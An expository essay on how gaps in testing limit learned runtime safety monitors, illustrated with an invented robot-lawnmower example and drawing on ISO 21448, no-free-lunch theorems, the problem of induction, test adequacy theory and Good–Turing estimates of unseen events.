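# Why testing coverage limits runtime safety monitoring

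## Runtime monitors, test runs and unsafe states

A runtime safety monitor is a component that observes a system while it operates and raises an alarm when the system has become dangerous or is about to. The alarm triggers a protective action, such as braking a car or handing control of a robot back to a person. Engineers have many names for these monitors, including safety kernels, safety managers, safety bags and emergency layers. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) lists these names in a survey of monitors for self-driving cars, surgical robots, drones and other machines that rely on machine learning to interpret their sensors.

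Many recent monitors use machine learning. Developers run the system many times in tests, record what happens, and train a model on the recordings to detect danger later. Such a monitor is less reliable in situations that no test produced.

### States, episodes and the two kinds of error

A robot lawnmower in a garden with a pond will serve as an example, with invented numbers. A state is a full description of the mower and its surroundings at one moment: position, heading, speed, the slope of the lawn, whether the grass is wet. An episode is one run from start to finish. *SMARLA* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023), which presents a monitor for software agents that learn by trial and error, defines an episode as a finite sequence of pairs, each a state and the action the agent took in it. The sequence ends at a state where the agent can take no further action.

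They define an unsafe state as one that violates at least one stated safety requirement. An unsafe episode is one that contains an unsafe state. If the requirement is that the mower stays out of the pond, every state with a wheel in the water is unsafe. The unsafe episode is the whole mowing session, including forty uneventful minutes at the far end of the garden.

Safety in this sense is relative to a list of requirements. A mower that runs over a hedgehog counts as safe if no requirement covers hedgehogs. The state one second before the mower enters the water does not count as unsafe, even if the mower can no longer avoid it, because the mower has not yet violated a requirement.

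A monitor is a function that, at step *t*, takes the run so far, (*s*₁, *a*₁), …, (*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ), and outputs "alarm" or "no alarm". It takes the whole run because earlier steps can contain information that the latest state lacks. For example, two wheel slips in the last minute can show that a mower without a moisture sensor is probably on wet ground.

A monitor can fail by missing a danger or by raising a false alarm when there is none. The detection rate is the share of dangerous situations in which the alarm comes in time. It has to be read together with the false alarm rate, because a monitor could avoid every miss by always raising the alarm, or every false alarm by never raising it. False alarms are a bigger problem when danger is rare. If one run in a thousand is dangerous and the monitor raises a false alarm in only 1% of safe runs, a thousand runs will produce about ten false alarms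 and at most one true one. An owner who has walked out to the lawn ten times for nothing may well switch the monitor off.

### Detecting a violation and predicting one

In runtime verification, a branch of computer science, a monitor usually checks a run against a rule written in formal logic. *Towards the Combination of Model Checking and Runtime Verification on Multi-Agent Systems* (2022) gives the standard definition of a monitor as a function that maps each finite run to one of three verdicts, "satisfied", "violated" or "unknown". The verdict is "satisfied" if every possible continuation of the run keeps the rule, "violated" if every continuation breaks it, and "unknown" otherwise.

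These verdicts are appealing because they are final, but they come late. For the rule "the mower never enters the pond", the verdict becomes "violated" only at the moment of entry, because until then the mower turns away in some conceivable continuation of the run. That is good enough for an accident log, but too late to prevent the accident.

A monitor that has to prevent harm must predict a violation early enough for the system to avoid it. If the mower needs half a metre to stop on wet grass, an alarm thirty centimetres from the edge is correct but too late, and should count as a miss. Lin (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, shows one way to gain time. The monitor forecasts the vehicle's path and checks the forecast, rather than the past path, against a written rule. In tests on collisions of a small-scale racing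 car with fixed obstacles, and of a race car with several moving ones, Lin scores the monitor on timeliness, recall (the share of violations it catches) and precision (the share of its alarms that are right). The method reaches high recall and timeliness, and it keeps updating the forecasting model during operation to limit the loss of precision.

Some loss of that kind is hard to avoid. Early in a run, the monitor has little data, and runs that will end safely look much like runs that will not. A designer can make the monitor raise alarms earlier, but more of them will be false. The right balance depends on how much harm a missed unsafe state would cause.

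### Three ways to build a monitor

The oldest way to set a monitor's alarm rule is to write it by hand. Analysts list what must not happen, then translate each item into quantities that the monitor can measure. Ferreira and colleagues describe an industrial robot platform that must not collide with a human. The rule compares the platform's braking distance with the distance to the nearest obstacle that a laser senses. Analysts can write this rule without a recorded collision, and anyone can read it.

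The translation fails when the relevant facts are in a camera image. An emergency braking system should stop for a pedestrian but only slow slightly for a moving vehicle, and a laser cannot tell the two apart. Ferreira and colleagues note that stopping for everything makes the car nearly unusable. Rules could instead specify what neurons inside an image-recognition network should do, but Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, call such rules opaque and uninformative from the standpoint of system safety. Researchers developed data-driven monitors because of these problems.

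In one data-driven method, developers collect episodes, label each as safe or unsafe, and fit a classifier that separates them. The monitor learns to recognize approaching danger if the recordings include enough unsafe episodes.

The other method needs only normal runs. The model learns what ordinary operation looks like, and the monitor raises an alarm when a state is too unlike it. This is novelty detection, which the machine-learning literature mostly calls out-of-distribution detection, where the distribution is that of the training data. It suits developers who have no accidents on record or who want to avoid causing them. But the alarm shows only that a state is unfamiliar. Ferreira and colleagues stress that some unfamiliar data are harmless and that some familiar data are harmful.

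Real monitors mix these methods. Lin's, for example, has a written rule on top of a learned forecast. A related classification by Dario and colleagues groups monitors by the threat they address. One group checks whether the system is inside its operational design domain, the conditions (weather, speed, type of road) for which its makers designed it. A second looks for inputs unlike the training data. A third looks for inputs on which the particular model in use is likely to fail. The last two groups are worth separating because a model can handle an unusual image and fail on an ordinary one.

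### From test run to alarm

The labelled method ties a monitor most closely to its tests. The makers run the mower 400 times between May and September with no monitor in place. They let every run finish, because a run that somebody stops at the water's edge has no label. They label the 40 runs that end in the pond "unsafe" and the other 360 "safe".

Next the makers group similar states, since the same position, heading and speed almost never occur twice. One group contains all states in which the mower is on wet grass, between half a metre and a metre from the water, and heading towards it. Another contains the same states on dry grass. For each group, they count how many of the runs that passed through it ended in the pond. The count is 35 out of 50 (70%) for the wet-grass group and 5 out of 120 (about 4%) for the dry-grass group. The remaining 230 runs never came that close while heading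 towards the water.

These percentages are the model. The makers set a threshold of 50%, and the monitor goes into the product: at each step it finds the group of the current state, looks up the percentage, and stops the mower if the figure is 50% or more. Applied to the 400 recorded runs, this monitor raises an alarm in the 50 wet ones. It catches 35 of the 40 dangerous runs, a detection rate of 87.5%, and stops 15 of the 360 safe ones for no reason. Lowering the threshold to 4% would bring in the dry group as well. The monitor would then miss nothing, and would raise 130 false alarms instead of 15. (A careful maker would work these rates out on fresh runs, because the runs that shaped a model flatter it.)

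Zolfagharian and colleagues follow the same sequence of random runs, labels, model and alarm, but their model is far richer. The mower's simpler model is useful because it shows where data is missing. When the mower heads for the pond on frozen grass on the first frosty morning, the count is zero out of zero, because no recorded run passed through that group of states. The makers can have the monitor treat frost like dry grass, treat it like wet grass, or stop the mower whenever conditions are new, but the 400 runs give them no basis for choosing. A neural network would make this gap harder to see because it returns a number for any input, and Ferreira and colleagues warn that such networks can be wrong with high confidence.

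### Why monitors exist, and the difficulty this makes

Tests cannot reach every case, so monitors must deal with many faults that developers would otherwise have fixed. Ferreira and colleagues give several reasons why checks before deployment fall short for machine-learning systems. Developers train these models on examples without writing a full specification, so nobody can say exactly where correct behaviour should end. The models' inner workings are hard to trace, and the space of possible inputs has too many dimensions to validate completely. Zolfagharian and colleagues add that formal proof takes a great deal of computation for the agents they study, and that agents are often trained in simulators and then deployed in environments that change over time.

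The monitor is therefore a second line of defence for the cases that the tests missed. But a monitor of the labelled kind learns about danger only from those same tests. If no test run went near a certain hazard, the makers did not repair it and the monitor has no example of it, so both defences tend to miss the same hazards. Reusing test results is still sensible, since they are often the only record of the system getting into trouble, and a monitor can give early warning of dangers that the tests found but the makers could not remove. Zolfagharian and colleagues defend their own monitor partly on that ground, and concede that no approach can claim to predict every unsafe state that is still unknown.

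### The four regions of ISO 21448

Car makers have a vocabulary for this problem in ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). The standard covers hazards that arise when nothing in the vehicle has broken but its functions are not good enough for the situation. Broken electronics fall under a separate standard, ISO 26262. *Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers* (Becker, Brewer and Yount, 2020), a study for the US road-safety agency, gives a typical case in which a car is driving itself on a highway in good weather, as its makers intended, and glare blinds the front camera.

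The standard has four areas for driving scenarios:

- Area 1, known safe: the designers know the scenario and the system copes with it.
- Area 2, known unsafe: they know the scenario and the system does not cope.
- Area 3, unknown unsafe: the system would not cope, and the designers are unaware of the scenario.
- Area 4, unknown safe: the system would cope, though nobody has thought of the scenario.

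This wording is from the 2019 edition. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) lists the same areas but uses "hazardous" and "not hazardous" instead of "unsafe" and "safe". The areas are made up of scenarios, which are stretches of driving, rather than single states.

Engineers try to move scenarios towards Area 1. *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022) explains that identifying a hazard moves it from Area 3 to Area 2, and mitigating it moves it to Area 1. For example, many lane-keeping systems follow the car in front when lane markings are missing. Becker and colleagues worked through the categories of a US database of fatal crashes and noticed that the car in front might itself be swerving. Engineers could then mitigate this hazard, for instance by checking the leading car's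 path against surrounding landmarks.

The experts Becker and colleagues interviewed agreed that Area 3 is unlikely ever to be empty. In *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*, Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024) explain that the standard therefore requires makers to argue only that the remaining risk is low enough, and to support that argument with statistical testing where unknown scenarios are concerned. They also point out that the size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk. A large Area 3 of rare, mild mishaps may matter less than a small one containing a single common and deadly scenario.

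The table places the three kinds of monitor on this map. It sorts scenarios by how the system would perform without a monitor, because a monitor that reliably stops the car in time is itself a remedy and moves the scenario into Area 1.

| Basis of the monitor | Known safe | Known unsafe | Unknown unsafe | Unknown safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled runs | Silent, if the recordings include such runs | Alarm, if the recordings include such runs | Alarm only if the scenario resembles recorded danger | Silent, unless the scenario resembles recorded danger |
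| Normal runs only | Silent, if the recordings include such runs | Alarm, if the scenario looks unfamiliar | Alarm, if the scenario looks unfamiliar | False alarm, if the scenario looks unfamiliar |
| Written rule | Silent, unless the rule is too cautious | Alarm, if a rule covers the hazard | Alarm only if the danger shows in a quantity the rule uses | Silent, unless the rule is too cautious |

*Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) oversimplifies by giving inputs unlike the training data as examples of the unknown unsafe region and inputs from outside the operational design domain as examples of the known unsafe region. Many unfamiliar inputs are safe and belong in Area 4, and a monitor that checks only for unfamiliarity cannot distinguish them from inputs in Area 3. Written rules also cover part of Area 3. For example, the braking-distance rule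 works for an obstacle that no engineer imagined, as long as the laser detects it.

A further problem for monitors built on labelled runs is that the standard counts a scenario as "known" if the designers know of it, even if they have never recorded a run of it. They may have found it by brainstorming or in accident reports. For example, frost on the lawn becomes a known hazard as soon as somebody at the mower company thinks of it, but a monitor fitted to summer runs is no better on frozen grass until somebody records runs there.

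## Why observations alone cannot settle untested states

The makers of the mower cannot solve the frost problem by studying their 400 recordings more closely. The reason is a short argument with three premises:

1. A learned monitor depends only on the recorded runs and on the assumptions behind the learning method.
2. Testing leaves some states unseen.
3. Two systems can behave alike in every tested state and differently in an untested one.

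Two such systems produce the same recordings, and therefore the same monitor. In the untested state, that monitor is wrong about one of them.

### Two mowers with the same test record

Suppose the company builds two prototypes with different tyres (the example is again invented). The rubber on mower A stays soft in the cold and grips frozen grass, while the rubber on mower B hardens at freezing point and slides. From May to September the tyres behave alike, so 400 runs with either mower yield the same recordings, including every wheel slip, and the makers build the same monitor for both. On the first frosty morning, each mower is 75 centimetres from the pond and heading towards it. Mower A will stop in time but mower B will not, so the monitor will either raise a false alarm on A or miss the danger on B.

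A more sophisticated learning method does not help. The assumptions in the first premise include everything the makers supply besides the recordings: which states to group, where to put the threshold, what to do with a group that no run passed through, and the random numbers that some methods use in training. These are all the same for A and B. Recording the type of rubber would let a monitor tell the two mowers apart, but the summer runs contain no data on how each type grips ice. A monitor that keeps learning in operation, as Lin's forecasting model does, can learn about frost only from frosty runs, which is too late to prevent B's first frosty run from ending in the pond.

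The argument also holds when a state does not always lead to the same outcome. On wet grass, 35 of 50 runs ended in the water. A and B can have the same chance of ending in the water on wet grass, the same chance on dry grass, and very different chances on frost.

Most engineers accept that testing leaves states unseen. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1970) calculated how long it would take to completely test one small component, a circuit that multiplied two 27-bit whole numbers. There are 2⁵⁴ possible pairs, about 18 quadrillion. At some tens of microseconds each, testing them all would take more than 10,000 years. The mower's position, heading and speed vary continuously, so its makers could not even list all its states.

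### What every monitor gets wrong on average

A state is dangerous if the mower would go on from it into the pond unless something stopped it, and safe otherwise. Suppose the tests have settled every state except frozen grass on level ground and frozen grass on a slope. Each of these may be safe or dangerous, so four labellings fit the recordings equally well. A monitor that stays silent on level ground and raises the alarm on the slope is correct under only one of them.

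| Level ground | Slope | Errors of this monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 1 (false alarm on the slope) |
| Safe | Dangerous | 0 |
| Dangerous | Safe | 2 (miss on the level, false alarm on the slope) |
| Dangerous | Dangerous | 1 (miss on the level) |

That makes four errors in eight verdicts. Any other monitor has the same total, with the errors in different rows.

There are 2ᵘ ways to label *u* unseen states as safe or dangerous. Any one unseen state is dangerous in half of these labellings and safe in the other half. The monitor gives the same verdict in all of them because the recordings are the same, so it is wrong about that state in exactly half. Since this holds for each of the *u* states, the monitor makes *u*/2 errors on average across the labellings. With 20 unseen states, there are 1,048,576 labellings and an average of ten errors. A given monitor makes two errors or fewer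 in only 211 of those labellings.

This is a simple case of the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert developed in the 1990s. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates them with bowls of oatmeal that are either tasty or not. Three yes-or-no features (temperature, colour and smell) give eight kinds of bowl. After someone has tasted six kinds, there are four possibilities for the other two. Every method of prediction gets both right in one possibility, one right in two, and neither right in one. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) explains the result by pairing each case in which a method does well on unseen points with an inverse case in which it does badly.

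On this average, a monitor that never raises an alarm in an unseen state does as well as one that experts have carefully fitted. But the calculation treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that the theorems need not hold for other measures of error, and monitor makers will usually want a different one. If a drowned mower is ten times as bad as a wasted walk across the lawn, always raising the alarm in the unseen states leads to *u*/2 wasted walks on average, while never raising it does as much harm as 5*u* wasted walks. Always raising the alarm is therefore better on average, but this average can't be used to decide which unseen states call for an alarm.

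### Real systems are not random draws

An engineer may object that nobody builds mowers by picking a labelling at random. A mower on frozen grass 75 centimetres from the pond behaves much as it does at 76 centimetres, whereas in most labellings the labels of neighbouring states are unrelated.

Rao and colleagues argued against Wolpert in 1995, as Sterkenburg and Grünwald report, that giving every labelling equal weight amounts to describing a universe in which learning is impossible. However many bowls someone has tasted there, their guess about the next new kind is no better than a coin toss, so all methods do equally badly. Wolpert answered in 1996 that other weightings favour one method as often as another, so anyone who relies on a method must show that the weighting in the real world suits it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that it is Wolpert who must justify both the equal weights and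 the assumption that possible worlds have objective probabilities at all.

They are right about that, so the claim that all learning methods are equivalent fails. This does not help the monitor much, because Sterkenburg and Grünwald keep a weaker statement that needs no weighting. For every fixed rule that takes data to predictions, there is a situation in which that rule does badly and some other rule does well. The no-free-lunch theorem in the textbook *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) has this form. Its proof averages over all labellings only to show that the learner does badly on at least one of them. The example of the two mowers doesn't need an average either, only that both mowers could exist.

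The objection also relies on knowledge from outside the recordings. Engineers expect frozen grass to be slippery because they have walked on ice, not because of anything in the 400 summer runs. If the makers set the monitor to treat frost like wet grass, they add an assumption, though probably a good one. Experience of ice is also data, but it is data about shoes and car tyres. To apply it here, the makers have to assume that the mower's tyres behave the same way, which is false for mower A.

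*What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) expresses this dependence as a formula. A learner's performance on points outside its data depends on the inner product of two lists of numbers, each with one entry for every possible labelling. One list describes the learner, and the other gives the real-world probability of each labelling given the data. The better the lists match, the better the learner does on unseen points. The recordings can rule out labellings but cannot determine how probable the remaining ones are.

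### A stronger claim that is false

A learned monitor can give verdicts on states that are not in its recordings. The mower's monitor gives one for every state in the wet-grass group, including positions that no run visited, and many of those verdicts will be right. A monitor limited to exact matches would be useless, because it would almost never find one.

The two mowers support a more modest claim, that a monitor's verdict on an unseen state is only as good as the assumption linking that state to the recorded ones. Hardly anyone would question the assumption that a spot on wet grass 71 centimetres from the water resembles its neighbours when there are recorded runs on either side of it. But linking frozen grass to any recorded state requires a guess about how the tyres will behave.

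Zolfagharian and colleagues write that "we cannot learn from what we have not observed", and that grouping similar states eases this limitation without removing it. Their monitor tracks the agent's estimates of its future reward. It can deal with unseen states because they explicitly assume that the patterns of change in these estimates that preceded violations in the test episodes can also occur in operation.

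A single correct verdict on an unseen state refutes the claim about exact matches but not the modest claim. Even a thousand correct verdicts on new summer runs would support the makers' assumption only for summer.

### Hume's problem

In 1739, the Scottish philosopher David Hume asked what justifies drawing conclusions about unobserved cases from observed ones, a question now known as the problem of induction. Sterkenburg and Grünwald divide his argument into two parts. First, logic cannot justify the step, because the unobserved cases could turn out differently without contradiction. Second, justifying it by experience is circular, because an appeal to past successes already assumes that the future will resemble the past.

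They treat the no-free-lunch theorems as a mathematical version of the part about logic. The part about experience applies to makers who argue that their monitor will cope with frost because it coped when they first took the mower to a new garden. That follows only if the ways frost differs from the recordings matter no more than the ways the new garden did, which is the point in question.

The philosopher Elliott Sober, cited by Sterkenburg and Grünwald, found a fallacy in Hume's view that all inductive reasoning rests on one principle, the uniformity of nature. Every inductive inference needs some assumption, but it does not follow that they all need the same one. The engineers therefore just have to defend a specific claim, such as that the mower's stopping distance depends only on speed and grip, rather than a principle about the whole of nature.

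They can also investigate a claim like that, for instance by driving the mower over frozen grass at the far end of the garden. In doing so, they assume that grass freezes there as it does beside the pond. Sterkenburg and Grünwald concede that such an assumption needs justification too, and that the demand for justification never quite ends. Still, an assumption about where grass freezes is much easier to examine than one about nature in general.

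### Safe if tested, dangerous otherwise

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman made the problem harder in the 1950s. He defined an object as "grue" if it is green and observed before a certain date, or blue and not observed before then. If that date is still in the future, all the emeralds examined so far are both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the observations equally well, but they imply different colors for emeralds that nobody examines until after the date. Telling someone to extend past patterns into the future doesn't help, because any set of observations contains many patterns that give conflicting predictions about the next case.

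A monitor can have a predicate of the same kind. A state is "dafe" if a test run reached it and it is safe, or if no test run reached it and it is dangerous. On dry, level grass at the far end of the garden, every recorded state was safe and therefore also dafe. The recordings equally support the conclusions that all states there are safe and that all states there are dafe. If the makers draw the first conclusion, the monitor should stay silent, but if they draw the second, it should raise the alarm at every spot the wheels have not yet touched.

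The definitions alone give no reason to prefer "safe" to "dafe". "Dafe" looks rigged because its definition mentions the test runs, but someone who had grown up with the word would have to define "safe" as "dafe if tested, and not dafe otherwise", which mentions them too. A better reason to prefer "safe" is that speed, grip and distance determine whether the mower slides into the pond, while an entry in the makers' test log has no effect on the tyres. This is surely right for a lawn, but it is a belief about how mowers work, and the recordings could not establish it because they contain only tested states.

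Testing also affects the safety of a finished product, because makers repair the faults that tests expose. Tested states therefore tend to be safer than untested ones, so "safe if tested, dangerous otherwise" is partly true of a well-debugged machine. A monitor built on novelty detection acts as if the description were correct, and its makers may want it to if a miss is far worse for them than a false alarm.

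### Which grouping to trust

Goodman called a predicate projectable if people can reasonably extend it from observed cases to unobserved ones. The makers of a monitor choose which predicates to extend in this way when they decide which states to treat as alike.

Suppose that in all 400 runs the wheels slipped on wet grass and nowhere else. The makers can then group the states near the pond by the moisture of the grass or by wheel slip. Either way, the recorded runs fall into the same two groups, with 70% ending in the pond in one and about 4% in the other. But if a moisture sensor reads frozen grass as dry and the wheels slip on it, the moisture grouping gives an estimate of about 4% and the monitor raises no alarm, while the wheel-slip grouping gives 70% and the monitor raises one. If the makers group by air temperature instead, frozen grass forms a group with no runs, so they have no estimate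 for it.

Wheel slip looks the most projectable, because slipping is part of how the mower gets into the water, while moisture matters only because it causes slipping. Philosophers would say that the slip grouping is closer to a natural kind, a class that reflects how the world is and not just what is convenient to measure.

The makers can also look for a case that separates the groupings before winter. They could lay a dry plastic sheet on the lawn, where the wheels would slip but a moisture sensor would read dry. If the mower overshoots on the sheet, the slip grouping has correctly predicted a new case and the moisture grouping has failed. Goodman's test of projectability was loosely similar, as it favoured predicates with a long record of use in past predictions. Even with a good record, the slip grouping would fail if the mower rolled smoothly over frozen grass and began to slide only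 when it braked at the water's edge.

### Testing as inference from examples

Software testers have the same problem, because they too draw conclusions about all inputs from the few they have tried. Dijkstra concluded from cases like the multiplier that tests can reveal bugs but never prove that a program has none. A newsletter essay, *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, mentions functions with a finite set of inputs as an exception, because a tester can try them all. For larger mechanisms, Dijkstra's point applies as long as the tester looks only at inputs and outputs. His remedy was to take the mechanism's internal structure into account.

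Fraser and Walkinshaw, in *Behaviourally Adequate Software Testing*, give an example like that of the two mowers. A twelve-line program classifies people by body mass index, which is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. The boundary between "normal" and "overweight" should be 25, but the programmer has typed 21. Five tests, with indices of about 17.5, 20.8, 26.2, 31.1 and 43.0, run every branch and every path. The faulty program and the correct one give the same five answers because no test falls between 21 and 25. Yet the faulty program would class someone who is 1.75 metres tall and weighs 70 kilograms (an index of about 22.9) as overweight.

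In the 1970s, Goodenough and Gerhart looked for a testing standard so thorough that any program that passed would have no errors. According to *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy* (Zhu, Hall and May, 1997), such a standard would have to be reliable and valid. It is reliable if a program that passes one set of tests meeting the standard passes every such set. It is valid if, for every error, some set of tests meeting the standard can reveal it. Howden's work had shown by 1976 that no computable standard meets both requirements.

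In 1983, Elaine Weyuker proposed a different standard, under which a set of tests is adequate if someone could infer the program from the test results. The five tests of the body mass program fail this standard because nobody could work out the boundaries from their results. *Software Testing as A Problem of Machine Learning* (Zhu, 2018) develops the connection between testing and learning, and summarises theorems Zhu proved in 1996. According to one of these, a finite number of tests can determine whether a program is correct if the program and its specification both belong to a set of functions that is learnable in the limit. A set is learnable in the limit if a learner who sees more and more examples of any function in it eventually settles on the right function and never changes its answer again.

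The theorem depends heavily on its condition, which explains its apparent conflict with the argument about the mowers. For example, 21 distances from the pond on frozen grass, from 0 to 20 decimetres, can each be labelled safe or dangerous. Without any assumption, there are 2²¹ possible labellings, more than two million. If we assume that danger begins at some distance and continues all the way to the water, only 22 remain, and two runs can be enough to identify the right one. If the mower is safe at 7 decimetres and in danger at 6, the labels for the other 19 distances follow. But if there is an icy dip in the lawn at 15 decimetres, the makers will have wrongly labelled that distance safe. *A Theory of Test Selection from Formal Specifications* (Bernot, 1992) makes this dependence on assumptions explicit by defining the adequacy of a set of tests through hypotheses about the software.

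Walkinshaw (2011), in *Assessing Test Adequacy for Black-Box Systems without Specifications*, uses a result from learning theory that puts a price on such assumptions. Suppose that *N* rules are possible before testing, and that the tester draws *m* tests at random from a fixed distribution. If

*m* ≥ (ln *N* + ln(1/δ)) / ε,

then with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule that fits all the tests is wrong in less than a share ε of cases from the same distribution. For many programs *N* is infinite, and the formula gives no figure until the tester assumes something. Walkinshaw therefore limits the length of the tests. With three possible inputs at each step and at most seven steps, *N* is finite, but it still has 7,723 digits.

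For the 21 distances, with ε and δ both at 5%, the formula requires 122 random runs if danger has a single boundary and 352 if any labelling is possible. The 352 runs are enough wherever danger lies. After them, the monitor may still be wrong about every distance the mower has never visited, but those distances are unlikely to account for 5% or more of the cases the mower will meet, provided that it meets each distance as often in use as it did in testing.

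## How much behaviour testing leaves unseen

The 352 runs on the frozen lawn put a probable limit on how long the mower will spend at untested distances, but not on how many untested distances there are. Engineers use several such measures of what testing has left out, and the same set of tests can score well on one and badly on another.

### Kinds of coverage

Code coverage is the share of a program that the tests have run, counted in statements, branches or whole paths. State coverage is the share of possible states that the tests have reached, and transition coverage is the share of possible steps from one state to the next. Scenario coverage is the share of situations on a list, such as "child runs across the lawn", that the testers have tried. A final kind of coverage weights each state or event by its probability in use. The missing mass is the total probability of everything that has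 not yet occurred in a test.

Suppose the mower's makers divide a lawn of 200 square metres into ten-centimetre squares and distinguish eight headings, three speeds and three surfaces (dry, wet and frozen). That makes 1,440,000 abstract states. The 400 summer runs might then score as follows, again with invented numbers:

| What the makers count | Total | Reached in tests | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
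| Lines of the control program | 1,200 | 1,200 | 100% |
| Abstract states | 1,440,000 | 360,000 | 25% |
| Transitions between them | 7,200,000 | 720,000 | 10% |
| Scenarios on the designers' list | 20 | 18 | 90% |
| Time in use, by state | 100% | 97% | 97% |

Code coverage is complete because the control program runs the same lines on ice as on grass. State coverage is low because the mower follows regular tracks and a third of the states involve frozen grass. The frozen-grass states hardly affect the last row, since few owners mow in a frost.

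State coverage can also overstate how much of the mower's use the tests cover. If the makers tested the mower in every state except the few hundred around its charging station, they would cover more than 99.9% of the states. But if the mower spends a fifth of its time near the station, the tests would miss 20% of its use.

For some of these measures, the total is uncertain. A list of scenarios omits whatever its writers did not think of. Even for code, Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues (2023) explain in *Reachable Coverage* that no general method can decide whether a given piece of a program is reachable, so a tester who has run 60% of the code may have run nearly all the code that can run.

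For a monitor, it is usually most informative to weight untested states by their probability in use, because an untested state does no harm if the system never enters it. This weighting also seems the hardest to measure, since it requires estimating the probability of events that nobody has observed.

### Estimating the probability of the unseen

Ecologists who catch animals in a forest have the same problem with species they have not caught. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) traces the solution to work by Fisher, Corbet and Williams on species abundance, and then to I. J. Good, who showed that the number of things seen exactly once helps estimate the chance of seeing something new. Good credited the idea to Alan Turing, and statisticians call it the Good–Turing estimate.

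If each run produces exactly one kind of event, and the runs are independent draws from a fixed set of probabilities, then each of the *n* recorded runs is equally likely to have come last. The last run added a new kind of event only if no other run produced that kind. A kind that occurs in only one run is called a "singleton". If the record contains *f*₁ singletons, the chance that a randomly chosen run produced one is *f*₁/*n*, and this fraction is the estimate of the missing mass.

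The algebra confirms this. If kind *i* has probability *p*ᵢ, the chance that it is absent from all *n* runs is (1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ. The expected missing mass after *n* runs is therefore

E[*M*ₙ] = Σ *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ.

The chance that kind *i* occurs exactly once is *n* *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. Adding this up over all kinds and dividing by *n* gives

E[*f*₁/*n*] = Σ *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹ = E[*M*ₙ₋₁].

On average, then, the estimate equals the missing mass of a record one run shorter. Since another run cannot increase the missing mass, the estimate is slightly too high on average for the full record. Calculating it doesn't require knowing how many kinds exist or how probable any of them is.

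Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, apply the estimate to software that volunteers test before release. They divide the number of defects that testers met exactly once by the total number of encounters, and call the result a conservative upper bound on the probability that a user meets a new defect.

Their own simulation shows that "upper bound" is too strong. With 20 equally common defects and 25 encounters, the estimate averaged 29.3% and the true missing mass averaged 27.7%, but the estimate was too low in 47% of the simulated samples. The bound holds for the average over many samples, so a developer who has only one sample when deciding whether to release a product can't rely on the estimate as a ceiling.

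### Two hundred rare dangers

Suppose the mower can end up in the pond in 200 different ways, such as a wet leaf covering a sensor or a hose lifting one wheel. Each happens once in 20,000 episodes on average, and no two happen in the same episode, so the total accident rate is 1%.

The makers record 2,200 episodes. *The Statistical Compass* gives the chance that one of *K* equally likely types stays unseen after *n* draws as (1 − 1/*K*)ⁿ, or about e^(−*n*/*K*). For each kind of accident, *K* is 20,000, so the chance of it staying unseen is about e^(−0.11), or 90%. About 179 of the 200 kinds are therefore still unseen, and their combined probability is 179/20,000, or about 0.9%.

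The makers don't know any of this. They have a record of about 22 accidents, in which about 20 kinds occur once and one kind occurs twice. Dividing the 20 kinds that occur once by 2,200 episodes gives an estimate of 0.9%, which matches the true figure. Most actual records would give a less accurate estimate, because chance alone moves the number of kinds that occur once between about 11 and 28, and the estimate between about 0.5% and 1.3%.

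Another mower has a single fault that puts it in the pond in 1% of episodes, so it also has about 22 accidents in 2,200 episodes. The chance that its makers never see the fault is 0.99²²⁰⁰, or about one in four billion. They see the same accident repeatedly, so there are no singletons and the estimate is zero. When they repair the fault, the accidents stop. The makers of the first mower can repair all 21 kinds they have seen and still lower the accident rate only from 1% to 0.9%.

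The second mower also gives a learned monitor 22 examples of one danger, while the first gives it only one example of almost every danger it reveals. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) proposes measuring this problem by the total probability of all states with fewer than τ recorded examples. With τ = 1, this equals the missing mass. With τ = 2, it is about 0.99% for the first mower, so nearly the whole 1% lies in kinds of accident with one example or none. Another version multiplies each state's probability by the harm it could do, so that drowning the mower counts for more than scratching it.

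All these figures depend on how the makers sort events into kinds. If they had entered every accident as "mower in pond", there would be one kind with 22 occurrences, and the estimate would be zero even though the mower has 179 undiscovered dangers. *Blind-Spot Mass* points out that merging states can only increase their counts, so the estimate from merged states is a lower bound on the gap among the finer states. If the makers instead recorded where each episode ended to the millimetre, every episode would be a singleton and the estimate would be 100%. The Good–Turing estimate also gives only a total for everything unseen. Dividing it among particular events, such as individual transitions between states, takes further assumptions.

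### New behaviour and dangerous behaviour

Counting kinds of accident works only if there have been accidents. Well-tested software may have produced none, in which case testers have to count something more common.

Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, treats all software testing as a search for species. Each test input is treated as an animal, and its species can be the path it takes through the program. Böhme ran AFL for a week on an image-decoding library. AFL is a widely used fuzzer, a tool that generates test inputs automatically and runs the program on them. After 12 hours it had tried 63.6 million inputs and found 4,944 paths and no crashes. Of these paths, 447 had occurred only once, so the estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was 447 in 63.6 million, or about 7 in a million.

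Böhme also estimated how many paths the fuzzer could reach in total, using the numbers of paths seen once and seen twice. By that estimate, the fuzzer had found only 77.6% of them, but the unseen paths together accounted for about 7 inputs in a million.

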